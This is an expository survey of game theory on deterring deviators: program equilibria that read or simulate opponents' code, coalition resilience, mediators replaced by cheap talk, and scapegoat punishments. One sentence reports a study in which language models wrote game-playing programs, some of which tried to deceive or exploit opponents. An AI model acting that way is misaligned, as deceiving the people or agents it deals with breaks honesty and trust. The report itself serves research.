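Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, use blame functions to prove that certain games have equilibria. A payoff is tail-measurable if changing the actions in finitely many rounds never affects it. Long-run averages and Büchi goals have this property, but discounted payoffs don't. Flesch and Solan show that if finitely many players have finitely many actions and bounded, tail-measurable payoffs, the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating.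 (The payoffs must also meet a mild technical condition, Borel measurability.)

In the first three of the four proofs, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions, so any deviation immediately reveals who made it. In the fourth, the players can randomise.

1. The players start with a strategy profile that gives everyone almost their minmax value or more after every history.
2. They follow a fixed opening after which their final payoffs are almost certain to be close to particular values. Anyone who departs from the opening is easy to identify.
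3. They then randomise as the profile requires. The target is a set of plays with payoffs close to those values, chosen so that any miss becomes certain after finitely many rounds.
4. As soon as it does, the blame function names a player, and the others hold that player close to the minmax value forever.

If Ann deviates but the play stays in the target, she gets about what she would have got without deviating. If the play leaves the target and the blame function names her, the others hold her close to her minmax value. The play could also leave the target and the blame function name somebody else, but this is too unlikely for her to gain much from it. Because the payoffs are tail-measurable, her minmax value is the same after every history, so nothing she does before they catch her can make the punishment milder.

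## What if the players are programs that can read or run one another?

In the games discussed so far, players have had to identify a deviator from the effects of the deviation. If they act through computer programs, they may be able to inspect one another's programs before anyone acts. The other players can then punish a deviation in the same round, so threats can work even in a game played only once.

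### Comparing code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action in an ordinary one-shot game. The players are in a program equilibrium if none of them could gain by submitting a different program.

In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bob both submit this program, both cooperate. If Ann submits a different program, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 0 instead of 1.

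Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) turned this idea into a folk theorem. A payoff profile can result from a program equilibrium exactly when it is individually rational and the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently. To support such a profile, each program contains a copy of the code that every player has agreed to submit, and the program follows three rules.

1. If all the code matches, take the agreed action.
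2. If one player's code doesn't match, help hold that player to the minmax value.
3. If several players' code doesn't match, take any action.

In the transfer game, Ann can only move money between Bob and Carol. If Bob's code is wrong, Ann's program takes 3 from him and Carol's program defects, so he gets at most 5 instead of 6. Ann doesn't have to work out who defected, because the code shows who deviated.

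Patience no longer matters, since a deviator doesn't get a profitable round before the punishment starts. The punishers don't need an incentive to punish, because they committed themselves when they submitted their programs. When the game of heads and tails is repeated, for example, players can't credibly threaten one another with a payoff below 1/4. But with programs, if Ann submits the wrong code, Bob's program can choose heads and Carol's tails, which leaves Ann with 0. The three players can therefore support an agreement that gives them only 0.1 each.

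This method is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If Bob adds a blank line to his code, Ann's and Carol's programs will punish him, although his program would have cooperated. If all three players make different harmless changes, no two programs match and the agreement collapses. Comparing behaviour instead isn't a general solution, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike.

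Some programs instead look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that several such programs cooperate with one another in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, even though their code is quite different. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as opaque as a large neural network.

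### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program that does this in two-player games. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against this one, and copies that move.

If Ann and Bob both submit this program, Ann's may run Bob's, which may run Ann's again, and so on. Each program in the chain stops with probability ε, so the chain is certain to end. At ε = 0.1, it contains nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it.

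Suppose Ann instead submits a program that defects with probability q. Bob's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting gains Ann 1 and Bob's defection costs her 2, so she doesn't gain if

2(1 − ε) ≥ 1, that is, if ε ≤ 1/2.

This is the condition for grim trigger with 1 − ε in place of δ. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous action.

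### Why three players are harder

With three players, a program could stop with probability ε and otherwise run both of the others. But each of those may run two more, and the simulations can multiply forever. Let h be the probability that a program finishes. It does so if it stops immediately or if both the programs it runs finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of finishing is no higher than the smaller solution, which is 1/9 at ε = 0.1. When ε is 1/2 or more, the programs finish, but each ignores the others at least half the time.

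Running only one other program avoids this problem, and in some games it is enough. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gains a player 1 and costs each of the others 1, a program can pick one opponent at random and copy it. Suppose Ann's program defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that Bob's does. Bob's program may copy Ann's, or it may copy Carol's, which also defects with probability p. Therefore

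p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Ann gains q from her own defections and loses 2p from the others', so she doesn't profit if ε ≤ 1/3. The programs could instead form a ring in which Carol's copies Ann's, Bob's copies Carol's and Ann's copies Bob's. Ann then loses (1 − ε)q + (1 − ε)²q, and the agreement holds for ε up to about 0.38.

Both schemes work because defection is a common punishment. When Bob's program finds that Carol's defects, it doesn't matter whether she is the deviator or is punishing Ann.

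In the transfer game, it does matter who deviated. Suppose Ann's program runs Bob's and finds that it defects. Bob may have deviated, or his program may be responding to a defection it found when it ran Carol's. Ann's program can't determine whether to take money from Bob or Carol.

To see that no choice of probabilities solves this, suppose Ann's program runs Bob's with probability a and Carol's with probability c, and takes 3 from a player whose program defects. Carol's program runs Bob's with probability r and defects if his does. If Bob's program defects with probability q, he gains 5q. Carol's response costs him 3rq. Ann's program takes 3 from him with probability aq, but with probability crq it finds Carol punishing him and gives him 3 instead. His net gain is

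5q − 3rq − 3(a − cr)q.

To deter Bob, a + r(1 − c) must be at least 5/3. Since r is at most 1, a must exceed c by at least 2/3, so Ann's program has to check Bob much more often than Carol. But deterring Carol requires c to exceed a by at least 2/3, so this rule can't deter both. Cooper and colleagues show that Ann's other possible rules fail too, such as punishing the player whose program she didn't catch defecting.

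### An imagined repeated game

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having the programs simulate a repeated game. Each program works out which round it is in and then runs all the programs, including itself, in every earlier round. The simulations always end because each program simulates only rounds earlier than its own.

A program finds its round by reading through a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The round is the position of the first number below ε. To place other programs in an earlier round, it gives them the same list with some numbers removed from the front. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the program is in round 3. If it removes the first number and passes on the rest, the programs that receive the list are in round 2.

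| Start of the list | Round | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| **0.04** | 1 | Takes its opening action |
| **0.35, 0.04** | 2 | Runs everyone in round 1, then responds |
| **0.62, 0.35, 0.04** | 3 | Runs everyone in rounds 1 and 2, then responds |

A simulated program can't determine whether there are later rounds, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round will be the last. Only the action in the final, real round affects the payoffs. Each round is followed by another with probability 1 − ε, so 1 − ε again serves as the discount factor.

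Ann's program now has a complete history of the imagined game. If Bob's program defected in round 2 and Carol's in round 3, Carol's defection was punishment for Bob's, so Ann's program takes 3 from Bob.

The method treats programs that behave alike in the same way, so adding a blank line to a program does no harm. It can require an enormous number of simulations, but most are duplicates. With three players, a program in round 11 would start a chain of 1,048,575 runs, of which only 30 are distinct. If the programs save and reuse results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε. If they don't, the expected running time is infinite when ε is below 1/2, even though the programs always finish.

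### When the programs share random numbers

If every program receives the same list of random numbers, they are all in the same round and all find the same history. This is very similar to a repeated game with perfect monitoring. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, a program equilibrium can support any feasible, strictly individually rational payoff profile. In the transfer game, the targeted version of grim trigger needed δ ≥ 5/6, so the corresponding programs need ε ≤ 1/6.

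A program might also use private random numbers, so a simulation of it might not match its real action. Cooper and colleagues therefore replace the simulated action with a special marker whenever a program consults its private numbers. The other programs can punish the marker like any other deviation. The marker appears even if the private numbers made no difference to the action, because no algorithm can always determine whether they did.

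The players could create a shared list themselves. Each would include a random string of bits in their program. The programs would combine the strings so that each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of players have a 1 in that position, then use the result to generate the list. As long as one player chooses their string at random, nobody else can influence the combined string.

However, a finite string can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a last possible round. A program that could detect it was in this round could defect safely, because no later program would simulate it. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit if the strings are long, but leave the question to future work.

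### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a shared list, each program draws its own. Ann's program might be in round 3 while Bob's is in round 8 and Carol's is in round 1. Each program still finds a consistent history, because it uses its own list for all its simulations. But one program may detect a deviation that another misses.

This doesn't matter if the payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. In the transfer game, Bob gets 3 or 8 from his own action, 3 or 0 from Carol's, and 3, 0 or −3 from Ann's. So his average payoff depends on how often each player takes each action, but not on which actions they take at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, even without shared random numbers, a folk theorem holds for all such games.

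To find the condition for the transfer game, suppose Bob's program defects from round k onwards.

1. Its own list puts it in round k or later with probability q = (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹, so Bob gains 5q by defecting.
2. Ann's program detects this only if it is in a later round than k, which has a probability of (1 − ε)ᵏ = (1 − ε)q. It then takes 3 from Bob.
3. Carol's program detects it with the same probability and defects, which costs Bob another 3.

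His expected gain is

5q − 3(1 − ε)q − 3(1 − ε)q = (6ε − 1)q,

so he loses by deviating if ε is below 1/6. The same is true of any other pattern of defections, because a deviation with total probability q always has a probability of at least (1 − ε)q of being visible to each of the others. At ε = 0.1, Bob loses 0.4 for each unit of probability with which he defects.

### Three pirates and two lawyers

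If payoffs aren't additively separable, it can matter whether the punishers detect the deviation at the same time. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates, Ann, Bob and Carol, have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

| What the pirates do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| **All cooperate** | 10 each |
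| **One hires a lawyer and the others cooperate** | 9 for the one who hires the lawyer, 10 for each of the others |
| **At least two hire lawyers** | 9 each |
| **Somebody defects and at most one hires a lawyer** | 14 each for the first two defectors in order, or for the only one, and 0 for everyone else |

The pirates agree to cooperate. Two lawyers are a shared punishment for breaking the agreement, since they reduce everyone's payoff from 10 to 9, whoever the defector is. Bob and Carol therefore don't need to know who defected, but they need to act together, because a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

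If the programs share random numbers, the innocent pirates can punish a defector together. Each program hires a lawyer if it finds a defection in an earlier round, and all the programs find the same history, so both innocent pirates do this. A defector gains 4 in the first round of defection and loses 1 in each later round, so the agreement holds if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, that is, if ε ≤ 1/5.

Without shared random numbers, Ann can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. Her program looks at the number just after the one that determined its round, defects if this number is below 3/4, and cooperates otherwise. Removing numbers from the front of a list doesn't affect this number, so on any one list her program either defects in every round or cooperates in every round.

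Bob's program simulates Ann's using Bob's list. With probability 1/4, it finds that Ann's program always cooperates, so it has to cooperate too. The same is true of Carol's program and her list. Each program can therefore detect the deviation with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what Ann's program actually does.

Suppose they both detect it as often as possible and respond by hiring lawyers.

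| What Bob's and Carol's programs find | Probability | Ann's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both find that Ann defects** | 9/16 | 9 |
| **At least one finds that she cooperates** | 7/16 | 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10 = 13 |

Overall, Ann gets 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating.

The other possible punishment is to defect. Ann is first in order, so she still gets 14 whenever she defects. When she cooperates, she gets 10 only if both of the others also cooperate, which has a probability of 1/16. Her average payoff is then

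3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32.

Mixing lawyers and defections can't reduce her payoff below the smaller of these two amounts, so she gains by deviating, however small ε is. If the programs had shared a list, both lawyers would nearly always have appeared when she defected, and she would have averaged only about 9.25.

### Can other simulations do better?

In some games, running a program more than once helps. Suppose Ann has 3 units of money and can keep them or send them to Bob. If she sends them, the money doubles to 6, and Bob can keep it all or return 4. They agree that Ann will send the money and Bob will return 4 and keep 2.

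If Ann's program runs Bob's once and sends the money only if it returns 4, he can profit by sometimes being greedy. Let q be the probability that his program keeps everything. His average payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is 2.25 at q = 1/4. If Ann's program runs his twice with independent random numbers and requires both runs to return 4, he gets

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is below 2 for every q above 0. Both runs finish because Bob's agreed program doesn't run anyone else's. Cooper and colleagues show that their own programs can't support this agreement without shared random numbers, because they run each program only once per round.

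More elaborate simulations don't help the pirates, though. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that learn about the others only by running them, but exclude agreements in which a program could punish a deviator by running forever. The depth of a program's nested simulations then acts as its round, and the program can detect only deviations that start in earlier rounds. Full cooperation fails whatever probabilities the players choose for these rounds.

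1. Let k be the last round that Ann's program reaches with a probability of at least 3/4, and suppose that it defects from round k onwards. If the others respond by defecting, she still gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers.
2. Let p be the probability that Ann's program defects and b the probability that Bob's detects this. Even if Carol's always detects it, Ann gains 4 with probability p(1 − b) and loses 1 with probability b. To deter her, b must be at least 4p/(4p + 1), which is at least 3/4.
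3. Bob's program must therefore reach round k + 1 with a probability of at least 3/4. But then Bob could defect from that round onwards. By the same reasoning, Ann's program must reach round k + 2 with a probability of at least 3/4 to deter him.
4. This is impossible, because k was the last round that it reached with that probability.

Programs that compare code can support full cooperation among the pirates, because Bob's and Carol's programs read the same text and both detect any change to Ann's code. It is still an open question which agreements simulation alone can support.

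### Simulating everyone at once

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ensure joint detection by having the players watch a single simulation together. Before the players act, a device shows all of them a simulation of the whole interaction with probability p, and otherwise makes them act immediately. The same rule applies to the simulated players, who may therefore watch a simulation of their own before acting.

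The simulated players must also have some chance of seeing a simulation. If the device always showed the real players one simulation and the simulated players none, anyone who had watched a simulation would know they were real. In the prisoner's dilemma they would then defect, because nobody could react to what they did.

When the simulations can continue, the probability that exactly k simulated rounds come before the real one is (1 − p)pᵏ. This is also the weight of round k + 1 in the average payoff of a repeated game with discount factor p. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games are strategically equivalent, so the folk theorem carries over to the simulation game for any number of players. The three pirates can fully cooperate if p ≥ 4/5.

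This works only if the players cannot tell a simulation from the real game. A player who could might cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real game. Unequal agreements are also possible here, as they are in repeated games.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also uses a shared random signal to coordinate the programs. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the signal depends on how deeply the simulations are nested, so all the programs stop at the same depth and each can safely run several others. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax value.

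Their programs also reveal the probabilities of their actions. If Ann planned to defect with probability 3/4, Bob's and Carol's programs could both get this probability from a single simulation. Cooper and colleagues' programs receive only the action that each simulation produces, so they need a longer history.

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply their approach to games in which players have private information. In one of their examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify the strength of its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. A program can be written to disclose such information only to programs that will keep the agreement. After a deviation, the innocent players withhold their information from the deviator but still share it with one another, which lets them coordinate the punishment.

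### Research beyond two players

Recent research on these games, also called open-source games, has mostly studied two players. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for repeated two-player matches. Each model could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some of the programs cooperated, while others tried to deceive or exploit their opponents.

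*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with lists of numerical parameters that players can adjust gradually. It defines the game for any number of players but analyses only symmetric two-player games, leaving larger populations to future work.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) provide computer-checked proofs about programs that reason about each other's code. They consider only two-player games and leave out simulation because it can lead to infinite recursion. They also study programs that receive only partial information about the opponent, and find that more information makes more cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. With a third player, partial information might show that somebody had submitted the wrong program without showing who.

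## What if several players deviate together?

Nash equilibrium only requires players to deter lone deviators, so both the folk theorem's strategies and Tennenholtz's programs can leave joint deviations unpunished. In the transfer game, Bob and Carol get 6 each by cooperating, but 8 each if both defect. If nobody reacts to joint deviations, the agreement is still a Nash equilibrium, but Bob and Carol can defect together in every round, which leaves Ann with 0 instead of 6.

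### Resilience and immunity

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a simpler example. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching to 1 together.

An agreement is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together, so a Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. Under ordinary resilience, a coalition gains only if all its members do. Strong resilience also rules out deviations that benefit a single member at the others' expense. Abraham and colleagues use the strong version for cases where one member can threaten, pay, or control the others, as when somebody hijacks several computers in a network. In both versions, members can talk and share private information.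 This can matter because a player who declines to bet on somebody else's secret may bet once the two can talk.

Some players may also harm others without gaining anything, because their computers are faulty or because they want something the others didn't expect. Halpern describes a group of bargainers who get 2 each if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, but a single player who leaves reduces everyone else's payoff to 0.

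An agreement is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. The bargaining agreement is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune. A (k, t)-robust agreement is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever up to t other players do. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. Nash's existence theorem doesn't extend to larger k or t, so some games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium for those values.

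### A punishment that survives a coalition

The k-punishment strategy extends the common punishment to coalitions. Let σ be the agreement. A profile ρ is a k-punishment strategy for σ if, for every coalition K of at most k players, every joint strategy φ that K could adopt, and every player i in K,

uᵢ(φ_K, ρ₋K) < uᵢ(σ),

where ρ₋K means that everyone outside K plays their part of ρ. If the players have private information, the inequality must hold even when the members of K pool what they know.

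For example, suppose five players face the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which a player's payoff is the number of cooperators, plus 2 if the player defects. They agree to cooperate, which gives each of them 5, and to punish a deviation by all defecting. A coalition that refuses to carry out the punishment can help one of its members most if that member defects and the other members cooperate.

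| Size of the coalition | Most that a member can get | Most that a punisher can get |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 4 | 5 |
| **4** | 5 | 6 |

Universal defection is therefore a 3-punishment strategy, but not a 4-punishment strategy. Halpern describes the idea a little more strictly, as a strategy that leaves every player worse off when all but a limited number follow it. Universal defection doesn't meet that description with three refusers, because a punisher can still get 5. The formal definition requires only that coalition members be worse off, since the threat has to deter only them.

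### Doing without a mediator

Many problems are easy to solve with a trusted mediator. If several companies want to know their average salary without revealing their own figures to each other, each can tell the mediator its figure and the mediator can announce the average. Abraham and colleagues ask when players can get the same result through "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

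A player may want to learn the answer while keeping it from the others. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues study this in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* using secret sharing, where each player holds one piece, or share, of a secret number. If everyone is supposed to reveal their shares at once, Bob can stay silent, read the others' shares and be the only one to learn the secret.

The first solution uses a mediator, who deals new shares in every round. With probability α these are shares of the real secret, and otherwise of a dummy. The players can tell which only after exchanging them. If any share is missing or the shares don't fit together, everyone stops for good.

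Suppose each player gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 2 if only that player does, and 0 if nobody does. If Bob withholds his share, he gets 2 with probability α. Otherwise the exchange ends and he gets 0, so he has no reason to withhold his share if 2α ≤ 1. At α = 1/2, the players need two rounds on average.

Stopping the exchange hurts everyone who wants the secret, so the players don't have to find out who disrupted it. The threat of stopping also deters coalitions too small to reconstruct the secret from their own shares. The players can then replace the mediator with more messages among themselves.

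### Detecting a lie without finding the liar

The number of players determines whether they need such a threat. Suppose that the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and that each player knows one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but two points determine it. (Real schemes use remainders instead of ordinary numbers.)

Let the line be y = 1 + 2x, so the secret is 1. Ann's point is (1, 3), Bob's is (2, 5) and Carol's is (3, 7). Bob falsely reports (2, 6). The three reported points no longer lie on a line, so someone has lied, but the line through each pair gives a different secret.

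| If these two are honest | The secret is | The liar is |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann and Bob** | 0 | Carol |
| **Ann and Carol** | 1 | Bob |
| **Bob and Carol** | 4 | Ann |

If Dave joins with the point (4, 9), then Ann's, Carol's and Dave's points lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four reports. The players can therefore identify Bob's lie and recover the secret without punishing anyone. With only two players, a lie would go unnoticed, because a line passes through any two points.

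In the general case, a polynomial of degree k + t replaces the line, so that k + t colluding players can't work out the secret from their own shares. Two different polynomials of this degree can meet in at most k + t points, so the players need more than k + t + 2e shares to correct up to e false ones. If they have to correct false shares from all k + t possible deviators, n must exceed 3k + 3t.

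A punishment reduces this number because the others only need to detect, rather than correct, lies by players who fear it. It might not deter the t players with unknown aims, so the others must still be able to correct t false shares. Correcting t false shares while detecting up to k + t requires n to exceed (k + t) + t + (k + t) = 2k + 3t.

These are the thresholds that Abraham and colleagues prove for players who send one another private messages without cryptography.

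| Number of players | Can they replace any mediator without a punishment strategy? | Can they do so with a (k + t)-punishment strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 3k + 3t** | Yes | Yes |
| **More than 2k + 3t, but at most 3k + 3t** | No | Yes, if they know one another's payoffs |
| **At most 2k + 3t** | No | No |

"No" means the players can't replace the mediator in at least one game, even if they accept a small gain from deviating. With one self-interested deviator and one malicious player, seven players can replace the mediator without a punishment, six need a punishment, and five may fail even with one. The impossibility proofs draw on Byzantine agreement, a problem in which soldiers must reach the same decision although some of them are traitors.

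Cryptography lowers the thresholds. If the players have a public-key infrastructure, which lets them verify who signed each message, an approximate solution requires only n > k + t.

### Why the conversation can't have a fixed end

In the middle range, players who have a punishment strategy can replace the mediator, but not with a protocol that always ends within a fixed number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game in which three players each hold part of a secret bit and must eventually name 0 or 1. A player gets −3 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right answer if everyone is right, and 2 for a right answer if somebody else is wrong.

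The punishment is for everyone to answer 0. A player who doesn't know the secret can then get at most −1/2 on average, by answering 1, so the threat works early in the conversation.

Suppose, though, that the conversation always ended by some fixed round. Everyone would then know the secret after a certain round, but one player, say Ann, might not have known it before. In that round, Carol could send Ann messages that fit a different secret. Carol would still learn enough to answer correctly, but Ann might answer wrongly. Punishing Carol afterwards would be useless because she would already know the secret.

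A random ending avoids this problem, because a player who lies too early loses the chance to learn anything. The expected length can still be short and independent of the payoffs. Ben-Porath had proposed a three-player protocol with a fixed limit, but this result implies that it can't work in general.

Messages that may arrive late cause a further difficulty, because a player waiting for one can't tell whether the sender is silent or the network is slow. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that players can implement a mediator without a punishment if there are more than 4k + 4t of them, and with one if there are more than 3k + 4t. The players write the punishment into a kind of will, which takes effect if the conversation never ends. The protocol must ensure that either all the honest players finish or none do, because the punishment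 may fail if only some of them carry it out.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* extends the results without punishments to sequential equilibrium, which also requires players to act sensibly after a deviation, given what they believe has happened. With no malicious players, more than 3k players are enough if messages arrive on time, and more than 4k if they may be late. In the proof, every coalition holds a "paranoid" belief that anyone else who deviated lied only to the coalition's members. It therefore expects the remaining players to carry on successfully and believes it cannot stop them.

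### Finding robust agreements by algorithm

A game between Eve and Adam can also help find agreements that withstand coalitions. In the suspect game, Eve wins automatically if the state shows that at least two players deviated. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) replaces the suspect game with a deviator game, in which Eve must also handle these cases.

In each round, Eve proposes an action for every player, and Adam then chooses the actions the players take. Any player whose action differs from Eve's proposal permanently joins D, the set of deviators. What Eve must do to defend a k-resilient agreement depends on how large D eventually becomes.

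- If D has more than k members, Eve wins.
- If it has exactly k members, none of them may gain.
- If it has fewer than k members, nobody at all may gain, because any other player could have belonged to the coalition without doing anything different.

For t-immunity, Eve must also ensure that nobody outside D loses when D has at most t members. Brenguier tolerates a loss of up to r. Brenguier also treats resilience and immunity as separate requirements, whereas Abraham and colleagues require resilience even while t other players misbehave. A profile of deterministic strategies is robust in Brenguier's sense exactly when Eve's corresponding strategy wins.

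If Bob and Dave break the radio users' agreement to stay silent by switching on the north and south transmitters together, Ann can stop only one of them from sending a message. The agreement is therefore not 2-resilient in the strong sense that Brenguier uses, although no user can gain by deviating alone.

The deviator game assumes that players see one another's actions, so D contains known deviators and can only grow. This differs from a suspect set, whose members are possible deviators and which can only shrink as players are ruled out. If the players saw only states, several coalitions might have produced the same play, and Eve would need a response that worked against all of them.

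There are 2ⁿ possible sets of deviators, so the deviator game can be exponentially larger than the original. But since D never shrinks, an algorithm can examine one set at a time. Brenguier uses this to show that deciding whether a robust equilibrium in deterministic strategies exists is PSPACE-complete when payoffs are long-run averages. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory, but it may take a very long time.

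### Punishing a scapegoat

The 2026 version of *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, by Nageeb Ali and Ce Liu, takes a different approach, which is to deter a coalition by making one member refuse. That is enough if every member has to agree before the coalition can act.

A perfect coalitional equilibrium is a plan from which no coalition can profitably deviate after any history. A deviation is profitable if every member of the coalition gains from it, given how play will continue. Coalitions can agree on what to do now, but they can't commit to later deviations. Everyone sees which players took part in a deviation.

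Suppose that Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Their monthly payoffs are as follows.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they decide only once, no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other. If they decide every month, such a switch can be punished by having Ann and Carol share from the next month on. Bella would then get 3 once and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 throughout, so she refuses to switch if δ ≥ 1/2. Carol would end up with her favourite roommate, but she can't switch without Bella. Similar threats protect the other two pairings, so the punishment is credible.

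The transfer game works similarly. If Bob and Carol defect together, the players can treat Bob as the only deviator. Bob and Carol keep defecting, and Ann takes 3 from Bob in every later round. He gets 8 once and 5 in each round after that, so he prefers to keep the agreement if δ ≥ 2/3. Carol would get 11 in every later round, but Bob won't defect with her.

This simple threat isn't yet a perfect coalitional equilibrium, because Ann and Bob could agree not to carry it out. If Bob cooperated and Ann took 3 from Carol instead, Ann would get 3 instead of 0 and Bob 6 instead of 5. The players therefore need a scapegoat for that coalition too. Ali and Liu build these threats from Fudenberg and Maskin's player-specific punishments. They prove that if no two players have equivalent payoffs, sufficiently patient players can support any feasible payoff profile that gives everyone more than their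 minmax value. In the limit as patience grows, deterring coalitions is therefore no harder than deterring individuals.

No member can be made a scapegoat if the members' payoffs always rise and fall together. In the game of heads and tails, all three players can agree to match in any round, and nobody has a reason to refuse. Every perfect coalitional equilibrium therefore gives them 1 each, whereas the lower limit for subgame perfect equilibrium was 1/4. Grim trigger fails for a similar reason, because it makes everyone suffer equally.

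### Secret payments

Carol could compensate Bob for being the scapegoat. Ali and Liu show that whether such payments within a coalition make the coalition harder to punish depends on whether the other players can see them.

In their example, a firm can buy up to 10 units from either of two suppliers. Each unit is worth 1 to the firm and costs nothing to make. In a single round, the suppliers undercut each other until the firm keeps the full value of 10. Suppose the three instead agree to split this value, with 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier, and δ = 2/3. The firm might try to make a separate deal with one supplier and cut out the other.

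If everyone can see the terms of the deal, the response can depend on them.

- If the firm gets at least 4 from the deal, the suppliers go back to undercutting each other forever. The supplier who joined gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, for an average of 2 instead of 3.
- If the firm gets less than 4, the players ignore the deal and return to the agreement. The firm has then lost money.

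Either way, one of the two has a reason to refuse. In general, if all payments are public, even players with equivalent payoffs can't protect each other, because a payment from one to the other gives them different interests. The players can then choose a scapegoat again.

If the terms are secret, the response can depend only on who made the deal. Suppose any separate deal leads to permanent undercutting. The firm can give the supplier all 10 this round, so the supplier averages about 3.3 instead of 3. The firm gets nothing now but 10 in every later round, for an average of about 6.7 instead of 4. No other response would save the agreement either, because a coalition that can pay its members secretly acts like a single player, and no equilibrium can give it less in total than that player's minmax value. Here each pair of firm and supplier must get 10, so the firm must keep everything.

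In the transfer game, Bob and Carol can always get 16 between them by defecting. If they could pay each other secretly, no equilibrium could give them only 12. To keep both of them cooperating, Ann would have to pay them at least 4 of her 6 per round.

Ali and Liu apply this result to wages. If everyone can see past wages, patient firms can agree to keep pay low, or workers can hold out together for higher pay, because the others can respond to the terms of any poaching offer. If only the employer and employee know the wage, these agreements fail. In a market with identical workers, each worker then earns roughly what the least productive filled job adds to total output. Workers therefore benefit most from transparency when they are plentiful and competition would otherwise push their pay close to zero. When workers are scarce, transparency is more useful to firms, which can agree not to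 poach from one another.
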